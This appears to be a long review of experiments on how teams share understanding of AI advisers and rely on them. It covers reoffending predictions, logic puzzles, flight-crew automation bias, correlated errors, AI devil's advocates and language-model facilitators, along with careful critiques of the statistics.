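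The third column shows the experiment's measure of shared mental models. After the puzzle, participants rated six statements such as "my team knows specific strategies for completing various tasks". The researchers measured how much the answers varied within each team and treated less variation as closer alignment. Teams with a misleading human voice were the least aligned, and those with a misleading synthetic voice were the most aligned.

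Zvelebilova and colleagues think an "us vs. them" reaction explains this. A team can easily shut out a bad adviser that sounds like a machine, and its members draw together against it. One that sounds human is harder to shut out, so it causes doubt within the team. The researchers cite the pronoun counts as support, reasoning that people use more pronouns when they can rely on teammates to know what they mean. But the correlation between pronouns and alignment was weak (−0.36, *p* = .115), and each condition had only five teams. The statistics for the alignment result are also inconsistent. The paper reports an *F* of 5.5 with 3 and 65 degrees of freedom and a *p*-value of .041, but that *F* would give a *p*-value of about .002. The 65 degrees of freedom also correspond to 69 separate people, although the spread of answers is a property of a team.

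Even if the result holds up, it concerns what teammates believed about their own team. None of the six statements covered when the Puzzle Master was right, so two people could agree on all of them and disagree completely about the assistant. The experiment also had no teams without an assistant, and none in which participants thought a person was giving the clues. It shows that a voice addressing the whole team can steer its conversation, but not that an AI does this more than a human adviser would.

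### Why teams used the words of an adviser they distrusted

Participants recognized the poor clues and rated the misleading assistant as much less trustworthy and less intelligent than the helpful one. Voice type did not significantly affect trust. Across all versions, 77% disagreed that the assistant was part of their team, and 93% disagreed that it was a leader. In the team that switched from "diamond" to "gem", one member suggested that the clues were meant to mislead them, and another replied, "we have to trust the Puzzle Master."

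Zvelebilova and colleagues attribute the uptake to where people direct their attention. A team that suspects a clue about the octopus focuses on checking that claim, so it has less attention left for incidental words like "gem" and adopts them without examining them. This fits the finding that bad clues made teams less willing to adopt the assistant's names for the curses but more willing to adopt its general vocabulary.

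Teams may also adopt the assistant's name for something because it saves effort, even when nobody is distracted. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs showed that partners have to work to agree on a name. When an assistant speaks to everyone at once, each member hears the same name at the same moment and knows that the others heard it too, so the team can use it without that work. Using the name also doesn't commit anyone to a theory. People can call a clue the duel curse while rejecting everything the assistant said about duels, and they more or less have to name the clue to reject what the assistant said about it.

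An older idea is that people sometimes adopt a computer's terms because they expect it to misunderstand any others. That idea fits less well here because the Puzzle Master could not hear, so there was no point in adjusting to it.

Trust was not enough to make a team change its words, either. Another team trusted its assistant, which was helpful and had a synthetic voice. When the assistant referred to the "quadruple bypass" curse, a member explained that they had been calling it "heartbreak", and the team kept using that name. They also kept "pirate" when the assistant said "eye patch". This team already had names that worked, but so did the team that said "diamond", so neither case is strong evidence.

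A clinical aid could influence language in a similar way. If it labels its alerts "deterioration", even staff who disbelieve and override every alert may still ask each other whether a patient is deteriorating. The word draws their attention to the patient's condition and away from the possibility of a loose sensor.

Researchers can learn only a limited amount about people's beliefs from a transcript. Shared words are good evidence that people are attending to the same thing and can refer to it easily, but weaker evidence that they explain it the same way. Jeong and Chi cautioned in 2007 that conversation can make people's knowledge look more alike than it is, because people acknowledge remarks without taking them in.

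In a companion study, Zvelebilova and colleagues looked for a change in beliefs. Participants worked on replies to customer complaints with either a formal or a warm chatbot. Before and after, they wrote what strategies a customer service team should adopt. The later answers of people who had used the same chatbot were not significantly more alike than expected by chance (*p* = .442). The answers were short and varied a lot from person to person, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

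### When the AI is a teammate

The Puzzle Master only gave advice, but the AI agents that Beau Schelble and colleagues studied in *Let's Think Together!* (2022) did part of the work. Teams of three used NeoCITIES, an emergency response simulation in which members coordinate to allocate scarce resources within a time limit. Some teams had one AI member, some had two, and others were all human.

Shared understanding developed similarly in all the teams, through repeated rounds, and communication sped it up. Teams with AI members benefited particularly from talking about actions and stating their goals explicitly. People trusted AI teammates less than human ones and felt that their teams had less shared understanding. Measured similarity between mental models was inconsistent in the teams with AI members.

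These results carry over only partly to an AI adviser. A three-member team with two AI agents has only one person, so it can't show whether people's impressions of the AI converge. A team with one agent has two people, but they are learning to work with the agent as well as learning about it. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review of the field, also lists the researchers' inability to assess the agents' own mental models as a limitation. The need to state goals may be specific to agents, which have to act on them. The finding most likely to apply on the ward is that understanding builds over repeated rounds of work and talk, since this was also true of all-human teams.

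Another NeoCITIES experiment, *I See You*, varied how much spatial information teams received. With more information, mental models tended to be more similar in mixed human-AI teams but less similar in all-human teams, although the follow-up comparisons were inconclusive. If the same information can have opposite effects on the two kinds of team, a display that helps people coordinate with an AI teammate may not help them agree about an AI adviser. The mixed teams also performed better than the all-human ones, and those with two agents performed best. A person's sense that the team thinks alike is therefore a poor guide to how well the team performs.

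### Questioning one AI together

A team that uses a language model can ask it to clarify its answers. In joint prompting, members share one conversation with the AI, agree on what to type and read the answers together. Seeing the same outputs removes one obstacle to a shared understanding of the AI. Members also reveal what they expect of the AI when they suggest a question or object to an answer.

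People who all watch the same ratings will agree more easily about what they have seen, but together they will have seen a smaller sample. On the ward, when three people each saw 20 different ratings, there was a 95% chance that at least one of them would see the aid's mistake. If they all watch the same 20 ratings, the chance falls back to 64%.

Talking with an AI also differs from talking with a person. Lindley and colleagues point to a 2024 analysis by Shaikh and co-workers, in which language models produced fewer grounding acts, such as asking for clarification, than people did and seemed to assume common ground. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists related problems, including very long answers and a tendency to reply in a single turn, that leave the person to do most of the work of reaching an understanding. In a group, members have to do this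 work with the AI and with each other at the same time.

*When Teams Embrace AI* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studied nine pairs of people with little experience of generative AI, most of them design or performance students. Each pair had two hours on a video call to design a stage set inspired by a Dylan Thomas poem, using the image generator Midjourney and, if they wished, ChatGPT. The partners shared one screen and usually one of them operated the tools, though a researcher sometimes typed for them when the network failed. Four pairs began with a plot and five with a visual concept.

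In interviews, participants said that writing prompts together encouraged them to try things out, deepened their discussions and helped them reach a consensus. When they disagreed about an idea, they could point to an image on the screen. They also asked for each other's opinions of the prompts and results to judge what the AI could do, and such exchanges could produce a shared understanding of its abilities. But they sometimes discussed how to word a prompt instead of discussing the design. Han and colleagues did not compare the pairs with people working alone or test whether partners ended up expecting the same things of the AI.

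People sitting at the same screen may not discuss anything. *It's Hard to Use AI as a Team* (Rosani, Farri and colleagues, 2026) followed 60 managers from 12 companies for five months. The managers, who had all used generative AI alone before, worked in teams of three or four and used ChatGPT to design a solution to a business problem. Each team met five times, for 30 hours in all.

In the first session, often within an hour, the teams went quiet and watched the screen. Their messages were short, such as "OK, go ahead", and the chat transcripts read as if one person had been typing alone. ChatGPT often proposed next steps before the team had agreed on a direction, and one member would choose for everyone by typing "OK, Option B". The teams skipped the stage of grounding in which members show each other what they have understood.

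The researchers then had the teams reread their transcripts against a checklist and gave them advice on working with the AI as a group. In the next session, most teams introduced their members and roles to ChatGPT, but they took longer to stop deferring to it. By the later sessions, they paused before each prompt to discuss what to ask and challenged the answers together. Average engagement rose by 30%, and two-thirds of participants said that conversation, alignment and collaboration in their group had improved.

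Every team received the coaching, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or getting to know one another. The researchers designed the advice they evaluated, and two of them work for the consultancy Capgemini. The survey also recorded whether managers felt more aligned, and people can feel aligned when they agree with the same phrase but understand it differently.

Lindley and colleagues observed a small scientific team that had moved from ad hoc use of AI to collaborative prompting, with written specifications and structured rounds of questions. The team wanted more consistent work from its AI agents, but the practices also helped members understand one another, partly by making them clarify their terms. Lindley and colleagues also describe XSynth, a system that turns each person's mental model into a diagram of linked ideas and then combines the diagrams into a shared one.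 Ten design teams that tried it reported a stronger sense of shared understanding. On the ward, such a diagram could include the walk to the bathroom, but only if the nurse thought to add it.

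## How group discussion changes reliance on AI advice

Discussion could either reduce or increase a team's reliance on AI advice. A colleague may spot an error that everyone else missed, or may talk the only doubter out of objecting. Few experiments have given the same advice to groups and to individuals, and two recent ones had opposite results.

### Judging the risk of reoffending

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked online workers in the US to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race, earlier offences and current charge. They also saw a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program that many US states have used. 93 people worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups. Group members discussed each case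 in a text chat and had to agree on an answer before moving on.

Everyone first practised alone on eight cases, seeing the AI's prediction each time and then learning whether the defendant had reoffended. COMPAS was right in five of the eight (62.5%), and the average participant did about as well (63.1%). The main part of the experiment had only six cases, and participants got no feedback on their performance during it.

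| | Alone | In groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Decision accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Understanding of the AI (correlation) | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the differences in decision accuracy (*p* = .452) and understanding (*p* = .344) are not. The last row shows how accurately people rated each fact's influence on the AI. Both scores are close to zero, so individuals and group members both understood little about what drove the predictions. Chiang and colleagues compared these ratings with the AI's behaviour but did not compare group members' ratings with one another, so the experiment does not show whether group members came to agree about the AI.

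Groups accepted correct COMPAS predictions 13 percentage points more often than individuals did, and wrong ones 15 points more often. COMPAS was right in 56.7% of the cases in the pool, so the expected gain in decision accuracy is 0.567 × 13 = 7.4 points and the expected loss is 0.433 × 15 = 6.5 points, a net gain of about one point. If COMPAS had been right 90% of the time, the same shift would have raised accuracy by about 10 points. Groups were no better than individuals at telling good advice from bad. Individuals accepted correct predictions 10 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 8 points for groups.

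### An opening remark and a tiebreaker

The chat window always opened with an automated message giving the AI's prediction, and many groups began by discussing it. "I agree with the machine prediction," one participant wrote as the first message in a chat. Some groups spent the whole discussion on whether the prediction was reasonable. Others discussed the defendant first and cited the AI in support of a view they already held, and some never mentioned it. When members could not agree, they sometimes used the AI's prediction to settle the matter. A member of one such group wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

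Tiebreaking could matter a great deal here, because 43 of the 92 groups had only two members after a third dropped out or was inactive, and every disagreement in a pair is a tie. Suppose each member is as likely to side with the AI as a person working alone (60%), members judge independently, and pairs settle every tie by following the AI. A pair then follows the AI 84% of the time, since it rejects the AI only when both members do (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%). A group of three that votes by majority follows it 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65% of the time. The average for 43 pairs and 49 groups of three is 74%, very close to the observed 73%. The same calculation predicts that groups would follow wrong advice 65% of the time (observed, 68%) and correct advice 77% of the time (observed, 76%).

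Groups could therefore have followed the AI more often without anyone's opinion of it changing, which would fit the flat scores for understanding. But the assumptions are rough, and the experiment's analysis of cognitive diversity is evidence against this explanation.

For that analysis, Chiang and colleagues used predictions that participants had made alone, without the AI, a few days earlier. They used these to work out how much each person's judgements depended on the defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. They classed a group as highly diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in conflicting directions. The 13 highly diverse groups followed the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups (*p* = .033), but were not reliably more accurate.

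Pairs meet this definition of high diversity much more easily than groups of three. If people's leanings were spread evenly in all directions, half of all pairs would count as highly diverse, but only one in 16 groups of three would. Most of the 13 groups were therefore probably pairs whose members often disagreed. If pairs usually settled ties by following the AI, these groups should have followed it more than the rest did. Chiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few groups. Comparing pairs directly with groups of three would be a better test.

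Chiang and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Starting with the AI's prediction may anchor the discussion, members who keep repeating it may put pressure on the rest, and people may go along with whatever the others seem to want. They also think that a confident objector can prevent these effects. In one group, a member wrote that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending. Another disagreed with the model because this was only the defendant's second offence and the first had been as a juvenile. The first and third members gave way at once.

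The confidence ratings fit this account. People who correctly overruled the AI in a group rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for people who correctly overruled it alone (adjusted *p* = .047). Nobody measured members' confidence before the discussion, so the group may have made its members confident, or confident members may have led the group to overrule the AI.

The gap in accuracy between Black and White defendants was also smaller for groups than for people working alone. Individuals were right about 48.4% of Black defendants, 14 points below their score for White defendants. Groups were right about 56.9% of Black defendants and 58.7% of White defendants. The gap was smaller even though groups relied more on COMPAS, which wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4% of the Black defendants in the pool who did not reoffend and 11.1% of the White defendants who did not.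 Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on four other measures of fairness.

After the last case, participants learned the outcomes and split the credit or blame for each decision among themselves, the AI and, in groups, their teammates. Chiang and colleagues then divided each share by an equal share, which is a half for someone working alone and a third in a group. For correct decisions, people in groups gave the AI 0.96 of an equal share and themselves 1.01, while people working alone gave the AI 0.89 and themselves 1.10. Blame for wrong decisions did not differ significantly. The result for credit depends on this adjustment, since the AI's unadjusted share was lower in groups, at about 32% against 45%.

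The participants were anonymous strangers with no legal expertise, working on cases that people find hard to guess. In a pilot study without the AI, participants were right only 47.5% of the time. Assignment to conditions was not fully random, since 22 of the 93 individuals had been due to join a group but could not find one in time. Participants received performance feedback only during solo practice, so the experiment did not test what happens when a group learns together where an AI fails.

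### Logic puzzles with a scripted AI

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found that harmful reliance on AI was lower in groups than among people working alone. Their participants were 46 master's students, 22 working alone and the rest in four-person teams. They solved 19 logic puzzles with help from what looked like a chatbot, but the researchers had scripted its answers and explanations. Thirteen of the 19 answers were correct, including the first nine, which were meant to build trust.

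Everyone had a minute to answer each puzzle privately. People working alone then saw the AI's advice and gave a final answer. AI-first teams saw the advice right after their private answers and had two minutes to discuss it. Group-first teams talked for a minute and settled on an answer before seeing the advice, then had another minute to reconsider.

| | Private answers, combined | Final answer |
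|---|---|---|
| AI-first teams | 57.9% | 78.95% |
| Group-first teams | 50% | 75% |
| People working alone | | 69.1% |

Natali and colleagues also measured automation bias, which they define as giving up a correct answer for a wrong one after bad advice. Teams showed less of it than people working alone, and group-first teams showed less than AI-first teams. Group-first teams were more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right, so discussing the puzzle first may have made them harder for the AI to persuade, whether its advice was good or bad.

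In Natali and colleagues' group-first teams, errors fell more after AI advice than after discussion. Combining the private answers by confidence gave 38 errors. Discussion reduced these to 32, and 19 remained after the advice. These results seem to conflict with the paper's conclusion that talking with peers improves performance more than AI advice does. However, the last step also included another minute of talk, so the advice may not account for all of the larger drop.

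The sample is very small. The paper mentions six teams, but its statistics imply seven (three AI-first and four group-first). One good puzzle-solver could raise a team's score on all 19 puzzles, yet the tests treat each answer as a separate observation. Even so, neither type of team scored significantly higher than the AI alone (*p* = .109 and *p* = .300).

### Private answers and other differences

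Natali's participants answered privately before seeing any advice, whereas Chiang's saw the AI's prediction from the start. Answering first gives people an opinion of their own to defend, which might have helped Natali's teams resist bad advice. But it cannot alone explain why those teams showed less automation bias than the people working alone in the same experiment, because both groups answered privately first.

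Private answers given before seeing the AI's advice could still matter in combination with discussion. A person alone has one earlier answer to compare with the AI's, while a team of four may have several, and a member whose answer was right can explain it to the others. To test this, researchers would have to compare individuals and groups, each with and without private answers, which neither experiment did. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, did collect private predictions from members of 120 groups before showing them an AI's prediction, but nobody in the main part of that experiment worked alone.

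The two experiments also differ in many other ways.

| | Chiang and colleagues (2023) | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Uncertain predictions about people | Puzzles with a logical solution |
| AI's output | Yes or no, from a real program | Scripted answer with an explanation |
| AI's accuracy | 56.7% in the pool of cases | 68.4% |
| Groups | Two or three strangers in a text chat | Four students in one room |
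| What counts as relying too much | Any final answer that matches wrong advice | A change from a right answer to a wrong one |

The type of task may matter most. Someone who has worked out the rule in a puzzle can show it to the others, who can quickly check it. But nobody can demonstrate that a defendant will stay out of trouble, so a person who doubts the AI can offer only an opinion. If this explanation is right, discussion on the ward should help more when a colleague can point to something checkable, such as a loose sensor, than when the team disagrees about how a patient will be doing the next day.

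If someone would have given the same wrong answer without the AI (the last row of the table), the answer counts as over-reliance under Chiang's measure but not as automation bias under Natali's. The two measures could therefore give different results even if people behaved the same way.

### Two-person crews

Long before this, psychologists had compared how teams and individuals used simpler automation. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their co-workers studied automation bias in aviation. They used the term for omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid did not signal it, and commission errors, in which people follow the aid's wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary information.

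*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments with students in a simple flight simulator. An aid announced events and indicated which button to press. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. In the first experiment, in which everyone worked alone, people with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for people who had never had an aid.

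The second experiment compared 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews. On average, they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six opportunities for each, and a second crew member did not significantly change either number. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the same conclusion.

A second person who checked independently should have prevented many of these errors. If each person follows a wrong instruction 54% of the time (3.25 out of 6) and either can stop the error, both will miss it only 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54). Crews would then have made about 1.8 commission errors rather than 3.25.

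The co-pilots may not have been checking much. Only the pilot operated the controls, and the co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. People also tend to try less hard when they share responsibility for a task. In a 1989 study that Skitka cites, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when spotting brief flashes on a screen.

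Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions did not reliably help, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias and how to avoid it reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors.

A parallel NASA study found automation bias in crews of professional pilots too. But that study had no pilots working alone, so it cannot show whether a second pilot reduced the bias. The students' results are better evidence on that question, although the students were novices with no established routine for checking each other's work.

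### Why a shared adviser produces shared errors

Groups can be more accurate than their members because different people make different mistakes. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting works well only if each person does better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. Sharing an AI can make people's errors more correlated, even if they never talk to each other.

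Take three people who are each right 70% of the time and judge independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

They now get advice from an AI that is also right 70% of the time. On each case, each person has a 50% chance of copying the AI and otherwise judges independently, as before. When the AI is right, each person is right with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. When the AI is wrong, that probability is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Overall, each person is still right 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 70% of the time.

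The majority does worse than before, however:

- When the AI is right, the majority is right with probability 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.939.
- When the AI is wrong, the majority is right with probability 0.35³ + 3 × 0.35² × 0.65 = 0.282.
- Overall, the majority is right 0.7 × 0.939 + 0.3 × 0.282 = 74.2% of the time.

Copying has lowered the team's accuracy by 4.2 percentage points without making any member less accurate, so an employer who tested people one at a time would see no change. The team also loses some of the disagreement that could warn it of a mistake, because all three people are now wrong together in 8.5% of cases, compared with 2.7% (0.3³) when they judged independently.

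Adding people does not solve the problem.

| Team size | Independent judgements | Each member copies the AI half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 75.2% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 71.8% |
| Extremely large | 100% | 70% |

The last figure follows from a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026). As a group of voters with something in common grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that the group faces a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In this example, that situation occurs when the AI is wrong, which happens 30% of the time. The same paper converts *n* correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between voters. The correlation here is 0.25, so three people are equivalent to two independent voters, and no team is equivalent to more than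 four.

A more accurate AI can make up for the lost independence. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), which studies decision aids as a source of correlated judgements, explains that a group becomes more accurate if its members' average error falls faster than their diversity. In the example, an AI that is right more than 70% of the time makes each person more accurate, but it must be right about 76% of the time to improve the majority vote of three people. An AI that is right 73% of the time would therefore make each member more accurate but the majority vote less accurate.

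Real teams won't match these figures exactly. People may copy the AI mostly when they are unsure, which would do less harm than copying at random, and they can explain their reasons as well as vote. But discussion can also add to the correlation. If three colleagues each lean towards the AI's answer because they have seen it, then cite the AI to settle any remaining doubt, its one prediction has influenced the result several times. Each may also take the others' agreement as independent confirmation.

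*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) suggests how persuasive unanimous advice can be. Participants made predictions alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AI models and gave a final answer. One of the tasks used the same set of reoffending cases as Chiang's experiments. When all three models on a panel disagreed with a participant's correct answer, participants kept that answer 42% of the time, compared with 75% when only two of the three disagreed. Following a unanimous panel is partly sensible, since it is more often right. The experiment shows that a single dissenting adviser can help people keep a correct answer, but the advisers were AI models, so it doesn't show that a dissenting colleague has the same effect in a team.

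### An AI devil's advocate

Researchers have tried to create dissent by having a devil's advocate argue against the favoured option, so that people have to defend it. When a person plays this part, the others may not find the arguments convincing, and the person may worry about being disliked, a social risk that a language model does not face.

In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), individuals worked with an AI that played devil's advocate. This reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, so people became more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

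In a 2024 experiment, Chiang and colleagues tested a devil's advocate built on the language model GPT-3.5 in groups predicting reoffending. Members first made private predictions, then saw an AI model's prediction, discussed the case and decided by majority vote. Some groups had no devil's advocate, and the others had one of four versions. Each version challenged either the AI's prediction or the majority's initial opinion, and either asked three questions at the start or took part throughout. The versions that took part throughout checked each message and questioned the writer's reasoning if the message analysed the case and agreed with the view being challenged.

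Only the interactive devil's advocate that challenged the AI's prediction significantly improved decision accuracy compared with having no devil's advocate (*p* = .047). This evidence is weak because the result is one of four such comparisons and would not remain significant after correcting for all four. It is also unclear how the improvement came about, since no version of the devil's advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice.

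The devil's advocate was also least reliable in the cases where the AI model was wrong most often. The researchers had trained the AI model without any Black defendants who had fewer than ten earlier offences, and its predictions for such defendants were right only 37.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the rest. Participants saw no such defendants during practice, so they had no experience of this weakness. The improvement in accuracy came mainly from the other cases. The language model acting as devil's advocate was given the AI's predictions but not told how the researchers had trained it, so it had no particular basis for objecting more strongly to predictions about these defendants.

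Groups with the interactive devil's advocate that challenged the AI wrote about 200 words more than groups without a devil's advocate, and made the most accurate decisions. But they rated their own performance lowest, and rated their teammates' information as less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did (3.8 against 4.4 out of 5). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable. It may make someone already in the minority more comfortable. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a study of groups with unequal power, a junior member said that an AI devil's advocate had made them feel less alone in disagreeing.

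## How teams combine members' knowledge of a case with AI support

Someone who doubts an AI's advice can explain why if they know something about the case that the system doesn't. On the ward, the nurse knows that the patient had just walked back from the bathroom. Such facts contribute to a person's domain model, their understanding of the task. Holstein and Satzger expect people to develop this model when a system gives them context for the data, and Srivastava and colleagues found that individuals who saw the context first were better at telling where an AI failed. But a system can display only the context it has on record. In a team, several people each know part of the rest, and they have to put it together by talking.

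### A hidden profile on the ward

Suppose the aid recommends moving a patient to intensive care, and the three colleagues know the following.

| Who knows it | Facts | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Heart rate is high; blood pressure is low; white-cell count is up | Transfer |
| Nurse only | The patient had just walked back from the bathroom, and has eaten lunch | Staying |
| Junior doctor only | The patient takes a steroid that raises the white-cell count; a repeat blood test looks normal | Staying |
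| Senior doctor only | The patient's blood pressure is always low; most patients look like this after this operation | Staying |

If every fact counts equally, each colleague sees three reasons for the transfer and two against it, so all three agree with the aid. Together they have six reasons against and three for. This is a hidden profile. The numbers come from a company takeover example in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2007).

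If each colleague shared one private fact, everyone would know four reasons against the transfer, which would be enough to change their minds. Yet Brodbeck and colleagues report that unaided groups usually find the best option in only 0% to 30% of hidden profiles. The studies they reviewed included both students and professionals, and covered medical diagnosis and business decisions.

Groups often make the mistake of talking about what everyone already knows. If each member of a three-person team has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 78% chance of coming up (1 − 0.6³), compared with 40% for a fact only one member knows. Groups also repeat shared facts more often than private ones once somebody has mentioned them. Longer discussions help, because the group eventually runs out of shared facts to introduce.

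The other common failure is bargaining over first preferences. Members say which option they favour, look for a majority and stop. Groups do this more when they have many decisions to make. In a 1993 experiment, groups made an average of 36 decisions in 56 minutes, and the researchers concluded that members exchanged opinions and paid little attention to anything else. Staff who handle a steady stream of alerts may behave the same way. An AI recommendation could make the problem worse by giving everyone a preference before they have shared any facts about the case.

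In Brodbeck and colleagues' information asymmetries model, people also find a fact more credible if it supports what they already think or if a colleague can confirm it. Only one person saw the patient walk to the bathroom, so the doctors may discount that observation. A group can therefore hear every relevant fact and still make the wrong decision.

The model also predicts what should help. Groups whose members disagree at the start discuss more thoroughly, and in one experiment they made better decisions even when nobody initially favoured the best option. Pretended disagreement seems to help less. Groups also do better when members know who knows what. *Knowledge about the distribution of information and group decision making* (2009) proposes that this knowledge helps by leading members to see the task as one that requires them to exchange information.

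### A facilitator for 281 groups

A language model could help group members share their facts without having access to those facts itself. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group had five decision-makers, who spent ten minutes in a text chat choosing one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event.

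There were ten facts about each city. With one point for each favourable fact and minus one for each unfavourable fact, the best city scored 6, the second 2 and the third 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and from those the second city looked best because it scored 3, while the best city scored only 1 or 2.

The researchers randomly assigned groups to four conditions. Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a single message at the start encouraging them to share what they knew. In a third condition, a sixth participant acted as facilitator. In the fourth, the facilitator was the language model GPT-4o, which posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Both facilitators had instructions to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of pros and cons, but neither had any facts about the cities.

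| | No facilitator | One message | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Facts mentioned put the best city ahead | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups facilitated by the language model mentioned, on average, 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no facilitator, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The opening message and the human facilitator made no significant difference. The language model may have done better because it addressed a particular member more often, in 68% of its messages compared with 25% for human facilitators. Some participants appreciated this, while others felt singled out.

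The groups' choices did not improve. The differences in the last row are not significant (*p* = .42), and the language-model groups chose the best city slightly less often than groups with no facilitator. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −23 to +6 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one.

The middle row shows that the groups with the language model went wrong when they weighed the facts they had mentioned. If they had simply added up those facts, 63% would have picked the best city, but only 23% did. They seemed to give more weight to facts about the second city, which everyone had favoured at first. Each extra point for the best city multiplied the odds of choosing it over the second city by about 1.5, while each extra point for the second city cut those odds by about half. This is a correlation, but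 it fits the idea that people kept judging new facts in the light of their first preference. Some groups may also have had good reasons to weigh the facts unequally, such as caring more about transport than about humidity.

### Private messages or group messages

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose among three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten attributes, rated "average", "good" or "exceptional", and participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members of a group saw four attributes, and each member also saw two that the others did not.

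A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had one facilitator that wrote to the whole group, and in the remaining third each member had their own facilitator that messaged them privately. The facilitators used GPT-5, which had access to the candidates' ratings only through the discussion. After each new message from a participant, GPT-5 scored the likely value of each of three responses, which were a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate argument against an emerging consensus. The facilitator sent the highest-scoring kind of message if its score was above 70 out of 100.

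| | No facilitator | Private messages | Group messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts disclosed about the best candidate | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Repetition of common facts, relative to no facilitator | 1 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| All three chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

Both kinds of facilitation significantly increased the number of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate. Private messages cut the repetition of common facts by about half (after adjusting for how much each group said) but did not significantly increase disclosure. Group messages significantly increased disclosure, but their effect on repetition was not quite significant (*p* = .056). The two kinds of facilitation did not differ significantly on either measure.

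The group facilitator's instructions listed which attributes each member held privately, so it could direct a nudge to the right person. A private facilitator's instructions listed only the private attributes of the member it served. The group facilitator therefore had, in effect, a transactive memory, which may account for some of the extra disclosure. A ward system would often lack this information.

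Participants rated the group facilitator higher on seven of eight usability questions, especially on whether they felt they were collaborating with it. One person who received private messages disliked that the facilitator "had different responses for every group member." Ratings of the discussion and of mental workload did not differ.

In the experiment, a group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so the success rate depended on how often groups agreed as well as how often they were right. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimous votes imply that facilitation greatly increased agreement, whether or not the choice was right. Without a facilitator, 23 groups were unanimous, and 65% of them were right. With private messages, 37 were unanimous and 70% of those were right. With group messages, the figures were 38 and 68%.

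Facilitation therefore helped mainly by bringing more groups to agreement. Private messages produced 14 more unanimous groups than no facilitation, and group messages produced 15 more. In both cases, 11 of the additional groups agreed on the right candidate. But the number of groups that agreed on a wrong candidate also rose, from 8 without facilitation to 11 with private messages and 12 with group messages.

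Many groups also voted correctly without combining the evidence. Córdova and colleagues identified which members had seen enough facts, in their own information or in the chat, to put the best candidate clearly ahead. At most one member had seen enough in 15 of the 26 successful groups with private messages, and in 10 of the 26 with group messages. The others may have trusted a teammate's judgment or guessed.

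In Córdova and colleagues' study, when at least one group member had seen enough to identify the best candidate, 23 of 40 groups voted correctly with private messages and 23 of 41 with group messages. These figures give little support to their suggestion that private messages were better at helping groups turn limited information into a correct vote.

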